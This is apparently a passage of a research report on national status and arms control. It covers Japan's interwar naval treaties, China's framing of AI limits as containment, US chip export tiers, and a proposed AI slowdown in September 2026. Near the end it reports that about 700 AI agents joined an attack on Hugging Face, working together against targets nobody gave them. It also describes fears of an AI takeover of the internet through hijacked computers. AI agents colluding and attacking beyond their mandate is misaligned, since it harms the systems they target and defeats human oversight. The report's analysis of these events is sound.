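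Barnhart also ran two survey experiments. Americans who read about US military failures or other countries' disregard for US rights supported more aggressive policies than those who read about neither. Anger explained more of the effect than humiliation or shame did.

Masterson's own experiments addressed the measurement problem by humiliating people in one setting and then observing an unrelated decision. In the laboratory version, participants could attack an opponent, and in one condition attacking cost them real money. Humiliated participants attacked more often, mainly because the higher cost deterred them less, as Masterson explains on JOP Blog. Masterson (2022) argues in *Humiliation and International Conflict Preferences* that this shrinks the range of settlements both sides would accept. If governments behave the same way, which is a big extrapolation from a laboratory game, a humiliated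 laggard would give less weight to the danger of an AI race and be less persuaded by warnings about catastrophe.

Renshon's experiment better represents real decision-makers because it included senior political and military officials taking a course at Harvard. Participants played an investment game for real money, and those who feared losing status were more likely to keep putting money into a failing investment. Feeling powerful reduced this tendency. Reviewers for the scholarly forum H-Diplo note that the effect of a threat to status also depended on personality.

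*A Preference for War* (Gottfried and Trager, 2024) reports the experiment that comes closest to the test. Americans rated how much they would approve of a president who compromised or fought over disputed goods. Their approval depended on whether the division seemed fair, and they were willing to gamble on war when offered less than a fair share. Aggressive language from the foreign leader made the same compromise less popular and war more popular. But these were members of the public judging an imaginary dispute, and a threatening speech may also have convinced them that the other side would break its promises.

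### Japan accepts a smaller navy

Japan between the world wars is the best-documented case of a rising power that accepted an inferior rank in an arms treaty and later refused it. In November 1921 the United States opened a naval conference in Washington by proposing to scrap many battleships and stop building new ones. The resulting treaty, signed in February 1922, allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3.

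Japan's navy had wanted at least 70% of the American tonnage instead of 60%. According to *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936* (Oh, 2025), Japanese planners assumed that an attacking fleet needed to be at least 50% stronger than the defender. Against a Japanese fleet of 70%, the American navy would be about 1.43 times as strong, just short of what it needed. Against one of 60%, it would be about 1.67 times as strong. The disputed 10% was only 52,500 tons, or one and a half of the largest battleships the treaty allowed, but by this reasoning it determined whether the American navy was strong enough to attack.

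The navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, led the delegation and accepted 60% anyway. He conceded that his opponents were right from a purely naval point of view, but thought Japan would be safer with a better international position and good relations with the United States and Britain. He also had a financial reason to accept a ratio that limited the richer United States too. Japan could not afford to finish its own building programme, let alone keep up with a larger American one, and he thought only the United States could lend it money.

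In return, Japan got the freeze on Pacific island fortifications that Kato had demanded. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the freeze made it harder for the American fleet to operate near Japan and improved Japan's chances in a battle there. Japan also kept its newest battleship, the *Mutsu*, which the Americans had wanted to scrap.

Visible respect seems to have helped too. The United States offered to scrap much more tonnage than Japan, and participants at a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment (2022) thought this display of fairness encouraged Japan to cooperate. The Japanese delegates reported home that the Americans were surprisingly friendly and had tried not to hurt their feelings or honour.

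The political scientist Rohan Mukherjee therefore uses the conference as a main example. In LSE's *Rising powers and their desire for status*, he argues that rising powers accept rules against their material interests when an institution is open to them and its procedures are fair. For Japan, the reward was a seat beside Britain and the United States as one of the "Big Three". His evidence, described in LSE's *Q and A with Dr Rohan Mukherjee on Ascending Order* (2023), includes secret Japanese cables that American code-breakers read at the time. Private cables are better evidence of motives than speeches because the diplomats did not expect the other side to see them.

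### The revolt against the ratio

Kato Tomosaburo's opponents in the navy, led by Vice Admiral Kato Kanji, thought that Japan's sovereignty entitled it to an equal fleet and considered even 70% a concession. Both factions wanted high rank for Japan, but Tomosaburo's expected to gain it by cooperating with the great powers and Kanji's by matching their ships. A desire for status alone therefore could not have decided whether Japan signed.

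For several years the cooperative faction prevailed, even after the US Congress banned Japanese immigration in 1924, a severe insult that set off protests across Japan. The new foreign minister, Shidehara Kijuro, saw no point in pressing the issue and dropped it. Japan took part in another naval conference in 1927, which failed mainly because Britain and the United States disagreed.

In 1930 a conference in London extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The treaty allowed Japan about 69% of the American tonnage in these classes combined, but only 60% in heavy cruisers. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi signed because he wanted to save money and considered friendly relations part of national defence. Most newspapers approved, and a crowd at Tokyo Station cheered the returning delegates in June.

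Kato Kanji, by then chief of the Naval General Staff, had opposed the terms, and his supporters accused the government of overriding the emperor's command of the armed forces. In November an ultranationalist shot Hamaguchi at the same station, and Hamaguchi died the following year. The Depression then discredited the politicians who had defended both the treaty and tight budgets. In 1932 extremists murdered a former finance minister, and naval officers killed Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi. The courts gave the officers light sentences, and many people treated them as heroes. Over the next two years the navy minister, Osumi Mineo, forced out the senior officers who had supported the treaties.

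By October 1934 Japan was demanding a "common upper limit". Matsudaira Tsuneo, Japan's ambassador in London, who had negotiated the 1930 compromise, said the Japanese people would see anything less as "a perpetuation of naval inferiority". Japan gave formal notice on 29 December that it would leave the Washington treaty, as the US State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1934) confirms. It walked out of the next London conference in January 1936, and the treaty expired at the end of that year.

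### Did rank drive Japan out?

Matsudaira's private remarks are the strongest evidence that rank mattered. In November 1934 he told the British that Japan would never build up to a common limit if the others accepted one, and that agreeing to parity in principle would make a "tremendous difference" in Japan, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation in the Prime Minister's Office* (1934). Papers Past's *Naval Treaty Denounced* reports that the following month Japan's ambassador in Washington said his country would even scrap half its navy in return for a common limit.

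But in the same conversation Matsudaira reportedly said that Japan wanted more than "shadow without substance". The British had suggested that each country bind itself to a building programme below the common limit, and he did not think his government would agree. A promise not to build up to the limit would therefore have been unenforceable. His answer is consistent with a status motive, since he described a binding promise to stay smaller as humiliating, but it is also consistent with Japan wanting the freedom to build.

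Other evidence supports the strategic explanation. Equal totals would have favoured Japan, since the United States had two oceans to defend and Britain had an empire, while Japan could keep its whole fleet in the western Pacific. The United States had also let its navy fall below the treaty limits, so Japan's actual ratio was better than the official one until Congress voted in March 1934 to build up to those limits. In October 1934, while the diplomats were still negotiating, Japan's naval staff asked for designs for what became the *Yamato* class, battleships far larger than the treaty permitted.

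Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, argues that leaving the system was strategically rational for the navy as an institution, because its duty was to oppose limits that endangered the country. In his view, civilian leaders should have overruled the navy for the sake of diplomacy, but failed to because Japan's political system had long given the armed forces too much influence.

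The four main episodes can be set against the test:

| | Form and respect | Material terms | Japan's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1922** | Friendly treatment and a seat among the top three, but a lower ratio | 60% in battleships, a freeze on Pacific fortifications, and savings | Signed |
| **1924** | A ban on Japanese immigration | No change to the naval terms | Stayed in the treaty |
| **1930** | Equality in submarines, but not in heavy cruisers | About 69% overall, and a third fewer submarines than the navy wanted | Signed, against the naval staff's objections |
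| **1934** | No recognition of parity | An American fleet about to grow | Gave notice to leave |

The 1924 episode is the cleanest test, because the American immigration law was a severe insult and the naval terms stayed the same. Japan's answer did not change, which Oh considers a serious problem for both Ward and Mukherjee. Ward could reply that resentment takes time to change who governs. Matsudaira told an American diplomat in 1934 that anger about the law was the real cause of hostility to the ratio. President Roosevelt called this "nothing more or less than a smoke screen", since Japan had signed another treaty six years after the law.

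The submarine terms of 1930 support the same conclusion. Japan's naval staff wanted 78,000 tons of submarines and got 52,700, the same as the United States and Britain. Parity did not satisfy them, because they had planned to use submarines to wear down an approaching American fleet.

Nobody ran the test in 1934. At the November meeting, the American delegate Norman Davis insisted that the Japanese should "go home with nothing in their pockets", so that their militarists could not claim a victory. Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, disagreed, saying the Japanese did not need concessions and only wanted to show that their delegate had stood his ground. If he was right, a formula recognising equality might have helped the moderates, although most of them had lost power by then.

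Rank therefore seems to have mattered most in domestic politics. The lower ratio gave hardliners a grievance that anyone could understand, and they could use it once the Depression had discredited their opponents. A treaty that openly ranks a country can be acceptable to the government that signs it and still become a liability for later governments.

### What China's leaders say and what its public thinks

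Chinese leaders often present technology as part of a recovery from national humiliation. Official history describes a "century of humiliation" from the first Opium War, which began around 1840, to the founding of the People's Republic in 1949, during which foreign powers invaded China and imposed unequal treaties on it. The slogan "never forget national humiliation" became popular only in 1915, more than 70 years after the war began. State media began to emphasise the century of humiliation much more in the early 1990s.

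In technology, the usual Chinese expression is *qia bozi*, or having someone's hands around one's neck. It became common in 2018, after the United States cut off supplies to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE and a state newspaper published a series on 35 technologies that foreigners could withhold. That year, Xi Jinping said that China could not get core technologies by asking, buying or begging for them. "Begging" suggests wounded pride, but *qia bozi* mainly expresses a complaint about vulnerability. A secure supply of chips would answer that complaint even if China stayed in second place, but it would not satisfy a desire for equal rank.

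The reaction to DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 had more to do with rank. Feng Ji, who produced the hit Chinese video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, wrote that DeepSeek might be an achievement on the scale of the nation's destiny. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had argued in 2024 that China could not remain a follower forever, and in February 2025 he attended Xi's meeting with leading entrepreneurs. The views of these prominent individuals do not show how much risk anyone would accept to avoid second place.

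The best evidence about the public comes from an experiment by Yiqing Xu and Jiannan Zhao, described in Stanford SCCEI's *How Do Narratives of Historical Victimization in China Shape National Identity*. They randomly assigned 1,890 Chinese internet users to read one of four texts. One, adapted from a school textbook, portrayed the Boxer Rebellion of 1899–1901 as a heroic struggle against cruel foreign powers. The others were a more balanced account of the rebellion, a story about China's Olympic volleyball team, and a piece on interior design.

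The textbook version raised an index of victimhood, suspicion of foreigners and national superiority by 0.13 standard deviations, which is a small effect. Its readers were also more likely to think that foreign governments wanted to slow China's rise. In disputes over trade and American sanctions on Huawei, they preferred retaliation to negotiation. The effect was larger among people without a degree (0.2 standard deviations) and absent among graduates. Xu and Zhao think they may have underestimated the narrative's influence, because most Chinese people have heard it all their lives.

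Social media may spread such feelings. In *Catching Fire*, Masterson (2024) studied more than 1.6 billion Chinese posts and found that when users posted about national humiliation, their followers became more likely to do the same and to write about using military force. People who follow each other often react to the same news, so the posts may not have caused all of this increase.

Neither study covered AI or measured what officials think. Nearly all the officials who would negotiate an AI agreement have degrees, and graduates in the experiment did not respond to the textbook passage. Humiliation may therefore affect Chinese AI policy mainly through what the government thinks the public would tolerate. But the government controls much of what the public reads about foreign powers, so it could probably prepare people for a compromise if it wanted one.

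Other evidence about Beijing's motives is indirect. In July 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai, and the *Qiushi* essay of November 2026 criticised exclusive clubs. Both fit a desire for membership, and specifically for a part in writing the rules. They fit ordinary self-interest equally well, because a country that helps write the rules can write them in its favour. China's complaint that limits on AI are a form of containment also fits either motive.

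### An insult in the chip trade

One episode comes close to testing whether status motivates Chinese AI policy. After the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that China was not getting America's best, second-best or third-best chips, and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The *Financial Times* reported in August that some senior Chinese officials found the remarks insulting, and that regulators responded by discouraging companies from buying the H20.

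Lutnick's insult may have affected the timing or severity of Beijing's response more than its direction. The chip and its price were the same before and after the interview, which suggests that disrespect changed the answer. But Lutnick had also given Beijing useful information about the purpose of the sales. If they were meant to keep China dependent, even a government indifferent to rank would have had a reason to refuse them. Beijing also had security and industrial reasons to avoid the chip.

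International meetings offer a weaker comparison. China attended two summits on military uses of AI, in The Hague in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. It endorsed the declaration at the first and declined to endorse the more detailed one at the second. Its standing was much the same at both, so the content of the second declaration is a more likely reason for the refusal than rank. But neither declaration was binding, and a state may care more about its rank in a treaty that limits what it can build.

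Little evidence meets the test. Gottfried and Trager's experiment meets it for members of the American public, and the H20 episode may partly meet it for Chinese officials. Japan's behaviour in 1924 does not, at least in the short run. No one has offered China the same limits on AI in two forms, one openly unequal and one equal, to see whether its answer changes.

### Pride as a bargaining position

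A trailing power has good reason to exaggerate its pride. If it says that its people would never accept an unequal treaty, the leader may offer better terms to save the deal. The claim is hard to check, and equal terms often bring material gains. The common naval limit that Japan proposed would have given it the right to a much larger fleet, and a common ceiling on AI would let China catch up.

The leader could learn more about the laggard's motives by offering recognition separately from computing power. It might propose identical legal obligations, joint leadership of the inspection body and a signing ceremony in Beijing, while leaving the amount of computing power each side could use unchanged. A laggard that mainly wanted recognition would find this attractive, but one using pride as a pretext would ask for more chips. The method is imperfect because a state would also ask for more chips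 if it cared about both, or if it cared only about recognition but thought it could get both.

Public appeals to national pride can also become a real obstacle to a treaty, even if they were insincere. A government that has told its citizens for years that foreigners want to hold them back will find it hard to sign a treaty that appears to do so.

### The leader's pride

Leading powers care about rank too. After the missile freeze of 1972, some US officials and members of Congress became preoccupied with matching or exceeding Soviet numbers, although the United States could already destroy the Soviet Union in retaliation. Deborah Larson writes in the roundtable with Rathbun and colleagues that they feared looking inferior would cost the country status and influence. President Trump's wish to keep the American lead in AI may reflect the same concern, but a lead also has military and commercial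 value.

This limits what formally equal terms can achieve. In the example at the start of this section, the leader gets 10 from joint restraint and 8 from a joint race. If treating the laggard as an equal reduced the leader's payoff by more than 2 through lost status, the leader would prefer the race, even though the treaty preserved its entire material lead. Whether such a deal is possible depends partly on the kind of status each side wants. If China mainly wants membership, the United States could grant it and still be ahead, but they can't both be satisfied if each wants to be first.

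Rivals could also compete for prestige in something less dangerous. Freedman (2025), in *Can Status Competition Save the World?*, argues that what counts as a mark of status can change, and that green energy may become one. Safety research could in principle become one too, but for now the United States and China celebrate their most capable models much more than their safest ones. When DeepSeek released R1, Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry and said the country needed to compete to win.

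## Why do trailing states call limits on frontier AI containment?

Trailing states call limits on frontier AI containment mainly because the only hard limits they have faced are American export controls, which restricted other countries and left American developers free to grow. China and many developing countries use language that comes from the dispute over those controls and from a much older one about who may have nuclear technology. The word containment applies much less well to a common ceiling on everyone's largest training runs.

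### From a right to development to a right to AI

The legal language goes back to the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Right to Development* (1986). It calls development an "inalienable human right" of every person and all peoples, and "equality of opportunity for development" a prerogative of nations as well as individuals. It asks all states to act, separately and together, to fulfill the right. It is not a treaty, so no state has to comply. According to the United Nations, 146 states voted for it, the United States voted against it, and eight states abstained.

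China applied the idea to AI in October 2023. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, declared that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, "should have equal rights to develop and use AI". It opposed "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". The text names no country, but China issued it a day after the United States tightened its chip controls, as International Business Times reported. China's UN ambassador had been blunter that July, when he accused "a certain developed country" of building "exclusive small clubs" in pursuit of technological hegemony. ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* interprets his remark as a reference to the chip controls. China was therefore demanding that Washington stop restricting chip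 sales. Neither government had proposed a joint limit on frontier training.

China's next text, a resolution on AI capacity-building (helping countries acquire the skills, computers and data to use AI), was milder. The UN General Assembly adopted it by consensus in July 2024. It asked richer countries and international organisations to share knowledge, train people and transfer technology on agreed terms. The United States supported it and gave up little by doing so, because the resolution covered only civilian AI and obliged nobody to sell chips. The group behind the resolution, which China and Zambia co-chair, has eighty members, counting both countries and UN bodies (Basu, 2026, *China's Pivot on Global AI*).

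Leaders of the BRICS group of emerging economies, which includes India, Brazil, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates as well as China, met in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. They called for AI governance that runs through the UN, meets the needs of poorer countries and respects each state's right to make its own rules. Later that month China published a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, addressed to all countries, that covers computing infrastructure, data standards and safety. Presenting China's proposals, Premier Li Qiang warned delegates of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

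A year later China created an institution to carry on the campaign. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that it operates outside the UN system, even though China insists on the UN as the main channel. Its founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Cameroon. Vietnam, Iran and Togo signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement in November, as reported in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and by then WAICO had 38 founding members.

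The day after the signing, Xi Jinping called for both access to AI and AI safety (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). He asked countries to encourage open-source AI, keep AI "always under human control", oppose "overstretching the national security concept", and prevent "new historical injustice in AI" by helping poorer countries build capacity. These requests are compatible as long as controlling AI doesn't require anyone to stop building it. Neither his speech nor the earlier texts address what should happen if it does.

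### A world in three tiers

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave many other countries a grievance like China's. The Biden administration wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries, and to keep the largest training clusters in the United States and close allies. It sorted the world into three groups:

| | Who | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Top tier** | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unlimited |
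| **Middle tier** | Well over 100 countries, including India, Brazil, the Gulf states, Israel, Poland and most of Africa | About 50,000 H100s per country in total for 2025–2027, and more for companies that passed a security review |
| **Bottom tier** | China, Russia and about 20 others, most of them under US arms embargoes | Effectively none |

The basic allowance did not depend on population, so it came to one chip for every 28,000 people in India and one for every 200 or so in the UAE. It would not have hurt India immediately, since the government's AI programme had secured only about 18,700 chips by then, but private companies also wanted chips and demand was growing quickly. The allowance was already too small for the Gulf states, which had plenty of money and energy for data centres.

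European governments also objected. The rule put ten members of the European Union in the top tier and seventeen in the middle, although they share a single market. The European Commission replied that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. American companies could still build as much computing power at home as they liked. The leader could therefore keep growing, which made the rule worse for trailing states than a freeze on everyone.

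The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before most of it would have taken effect. Its Commerce Department conceded the critics' main point, that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". American policy then moved towards selling AI technology abroad. At a New Delhi summit in February 2026, Basu reports, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said the United States wanted the world to use "the American AI stack". A government that wants to sell chips to India and Brazil is hardly trying to contain them, although it may want to keep them dependent on it.

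Separate deals replaced the tiers. In May 2025 the UAE reached a preliminary deal to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, ten times what the rule would have allowed it over three years. In July 2026, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Washington relaxed its chip curbs on the UAE again after the country's support in the Iran conflict. The UAE got its chips by being useful to the United States, so its example doesn't help countries with less to offer.

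The US government also kept the power to cut off access. Its November 2026 export rule reinstated licence requirements for advanced chips going to five countries, including Brazil and Indonesia, which had just helped found WAICO. When it took two of Anthropic's models off the market that summer, foreign customers lost access through a decision their governments had no part in. Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks such sudden changes make China look like the more predictable partner.

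### India and "nuclear apartheid"

India had made much the same argument about nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without the bomb would give up the option of building one and let inspectors check their nuclear facilities. In return, the parties recognised an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and agreed to share equipment and knowledge for it. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

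India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. During the negotiations, it had asked for a balance of obligations between countries with and without nuclear weapons. The final treaty required inspections only of countries without them and set no deadline for the five recognized nuclear powers to disarm. Indian officials came to call this "nuclear apartheid". After India's nuclear tests in 1998, Jaswant Singh, soon to be foreign minister, used the phrase in the title of an article defending the tests.

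The description was accurate, because the treaty did sort states permanently into two classes. But India also had a security reason to want the weapon, since it had lost a border war to China in 1962 and China had tested a nuclear bomb in 1964. A true complaint about inequality can also be useful to a government that wants the weapon for other reasons.

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, also showed why the leaders worried about sharing. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. Supplier countries responded by forming a group to restrict nuclear exports, and India spent more than thirty years largely cut off from foreign civilian nuclear technology. By refusing the bargain, India therefore lost some of the development that the bargain was supposed to protect. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from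 their rules, so it eventually regained access without signing the treaty.

Peaceful use is even harder to separate from dangerous use in AI than in nuclear technology. A power station needs uranium enriched to only a few per cent and most bombs need far more, so inspectors can measure enrichment to help tell the two uses apart. But the same AI model can repair software or break into it.

### Testing the argument

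The case for calling limits on frontier AI containment has four steps:

1. All countries have an equal right to develop, and development now depends on AI.
2. Limits on frontier AI would hold back that development.
3. The limits would keep today's leaders in front.
4. The leaders choose the limits, and they choose them for that reason.

The 1986 Declaration supports a right to take part in development and enjoy the results, but it contains no right to build a particular technology. China's 2023 Initiative claimed an equal right to develop AI as well as use it. Even an equal right to develop AI wouldn't entitle a country to expose everyone else to a risk of catastrophe. This objection applies first to the United States, because its developers are closest to building whatever turns out to be dangerous.

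Whether a limit would hold back development depends on how high it is set. The ceiling discussed earlier, 100,000 H100-equivalents per training run, is twice the Diffusion Rule's basic allowance for a whole country. It would stop a few American companies and hardly anyone else. It also wouldn't affect most of what poorer countries want from AI. *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026) reports that governments from Nairobi to Jakarta increasingly see AI as a practical tool for public services and economic growth, not as an abstract frontier technology. A clinic or a tax office can do a great deal with existing models.

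Limits on frontier AI would still hurt developing countries indirectly. These countries get many of their best models free, as open weights, a few months after comparable closed ones appear. If frontier models stopped improving for a year, the free models would catch up and then stop improving too, so users in rich and developing countries alike would get the next improvement about a year late.

Some proposals would restrict much smaller projects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes an example treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, which 1,000 H100s could complete in about a month, and require owners to declare any cluster larger than 16 H100s. In early 2025, India's public programme already had more than ten times the chips needed to exceed the training limit, and a well-equipped university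 would have to declare its computers. People could keep using today's AI services, but a country that wanted to train a competitive model in its own languages might not be able to, so the objection about development is much stronger against a limit this low.

The third step, about keeping the leaders in front, depends mostly on who may exceed the ceiling. Suppose the same ceiling applies to everyone, and a country's largest training run is one-hundredth of it but grows 2.5-fold a year, about as fast as the amount of AI compute the world adds each quarter is growing. The country would catch up with the leaders at the ceiling in about five years. It might object that the ceiling kept everyone poorer, but not that the ceiling kept it behind. If only existing frontier developers could get licences to exceed the ceiling, the arrangement would resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty and could fairly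 be called "containment".

Trailing states also have reason to ask who would set a limit and who could change it. The United States set the Diffusion Rule's thresholds alone, and it had already tightened its earlier chip limits once, in 2023. A limit that looks harmless to India today could become a serious obstacle if American officials could change it on their own. An agreed procedure for changing the limit therefore matters to such states almost as much as the limit itself.

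The claim about motives is the weakest as a general rule. It is largely true of the chip controls, whose supporters openly want to preserve an American lead. It does not fit the proposed treaty on superintelligence, which by its own account would give up the US technological lead. It also fits the Trump administration poorly, since that administration has mostly opposed limits on AI. On 2 September 2026, Group of 20 ministers, including China's and India's, agreed on policies to promote innovation. Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presented the agreement as the start of an American answer to WAICO. But a limit proposed in good faith can still lock in a lead, and a state that has faced one kind of limit can reasonably want to see the terms of the next before it believes that the purpose has changed.

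### States too far behind to win

Most countries have no chance of building the most advanced AI first, so they have little to lose from a slowdown and a lot to lose from a catastrophe. Suppose safe advanced AI is worth 10 to such a country, whoever builds it. A race would bring it sooner, adding 2, but would carry a 15% risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe only meant getting no benefit from AI, the race would be worth 0.85 × 12 = 10.2, slightly more than the 10 from a slowdown. If a catastrophe also destroyed things worth 10 that the country already has, the race would be worth 10.2 − 0.15 × 10 = 8.7. The country should then want the leaders to slow down.

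These numbers are invented, but they show why a distant laggard can want something different from a close one. Restraint could keep China from winning a race that it might win but Togo could not. Fear of exclusion could still turn a natural supporter of restraint like Togo against it. If the slowdown came with chip rules that cut the value of AI to Togo from 10 to 8, Togo would prefer the race.

Countries without nuclear weapons have often behaved as this reasoning suggests. In July 2017, 122 of them voted for a treaty to ban nuclear weapons, in negotiations that every nuclear-armed state boycotted. A vote on autonomous weapons in December 2024 was similar, with 166 states supporting new UN consultations while Russia voted against and China and India abstained. The match is imperfect because the United States, the leading AI power, voted in favour. Both votes also concerned weapons, which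 threaten weaker states more visibly than a training run does.

Few of these governments have asked the leading powers to stop developing frontier AI. In their joint texts, they ask for access instead. One likely reason is that training and cheap models bring benefits that voters can see soon, while a small state has little influence over what a laboratory in California does. More than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state signed a call for "red lines" in 2025, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, but former leaders do not speak for governments. The fact that few governments have asked for a halt is weak evidence that they would oppose a common limit, because nobody has offered them one with guaranteed access to the AI below it.

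### China as laggard and leader

China speaks for these countries but is far ahead of nearly all of them, and in AI it trails only the United States. Johanna Costigan writes in DigiChina that its claim to belong to the developing world is increasingly strained. China shares these countries' interest in access to chips, but not all of their interests. A developing country would benefit from having both American and Chinese models available, with neither supplier able to cut it off, while China would benefit more if that country came to depend on Chinese models.

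Many governments seem aware of this. In May 2026 Basu found that developing countries used Chinese products and attended Chinese seminars without endorsing Beijing's wider vision. The 38 founders of WAICO have since gone further, but they are still a minority. India did not join. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) suggests that security concerns and India's other alignments may be the reason, and warns that staying out could leave it with less influence over the rules. India's difficulty, according to Kapoor and Saad, is that it is wary of technological dependency but has yet to develop its own AI capabilities. A Chinese bloc could reproduce the problem India had with American tiers.

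China's offers are also modest compared with its language about historical injustice. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years. The Group of 77, the main UN coalition of developing countries, has more than 130 members, so an even split would give each fewer than 40 places. He also promised a weather-warning system for 30 countries and AI centres with several regional organisations. Blablová told CEIAS that WAICO seems mostly to bring together projects that China was already running with individual countries. Such projects can still be valuable, especially to governments that get no comparable offer from Washington.

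The principles constrain China least where following them would require it to give up the most. Its 2023 Initiative opposed disrupting the AI supply chain through monopolies and unilateral coercive measures, yet in 2025 China used its near-monopoly in rare earths in this way. It was responding to American measures, but its licensing requirements applied to every buyer. Reuters reported that Maruti Suzuki, India's largest carmaker, cut production targets for its first electric car because of the resulting shortage. A rule against coercive supply controls would have protected India from China's restrictions, as well as protecting China from American ones.

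Open source is the more important test, because free models are the most useful thing China gives to poorer countries. Beijing Review's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) encourages open-source development "in a responsible manner" and respects "the independent choices of enterprises", which leaves Chinese companies free to close their models. They may want to, because larger models need more revenue and become riskier to release, as Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China points out in DigiChina. She also expects stricter Chinese rules on what developers may publish. If Beijing held back its best models for safety reasons, WAICO's members could use China's own words to accuse it of containment.

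China regulates AI at home, and Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks its leaders are taking safety more seriously as its models approach the frontier. But China has not offered to submit those models to its new World AI Cooperation Organization. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the founding agreement commits members to cooperation and to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". The article mentions no limits on training runs and no inspections of data centres.

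## What happened when a slowdown was proposed in September 2026?

The heads of several American AI companies backed the slowdown that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed on 12 September 2026, but the American and Chinese governments did not. President Trump played the idea down, and Beijing called it a plan to contain China. Two weeks later the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. By early December they had not agreed on any limit on the pace of development.

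### The weeks before the essay

METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined the July attack on Hugging Face. The July open letter from AI company employees had more than 1,300 signatures by September.

In *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, Mok (2026) dates the start of the debate to 8 September, when researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. The resignation announcement on X had 172 million views when Mok wrote about it.

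The US government was more worried about China that week. The FBI and two other agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in September that the United States could not slow down because China would not. He also told a Breitbart News event that keeping the American lead was critical, according to People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

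### What Amodei proposed

In January, Amodei thought slowing down was impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) describes his September essay as a change of course.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for a slowdown. First, AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. Second, in the Hugging Face attack, agents had worked together against targets nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He still wanted companies to train new models, but slowly enough to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm that it was.

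His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside experts the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this was legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
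3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

The first step resembles the outside tracking that Fudenberg and Koh suggested as a way to stop firms from cheating in secret. But the step would mostly reassure other American companies, because Beijing would have to trust evaluators whom American companies had let in.

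In passages quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), Amodei also wrote that the slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies held over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. He argued that if they slowed by more than that, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. Those projects would run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid and, if nothing went wrong, could enable China to dominate democracies militarily.

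Amodei therefore also wanted a longer lead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of foreign data centres. He also wanted action against unauthorised distillation. He believed these measures, if done well, would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

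### How long a slowdown can the lead pay for?

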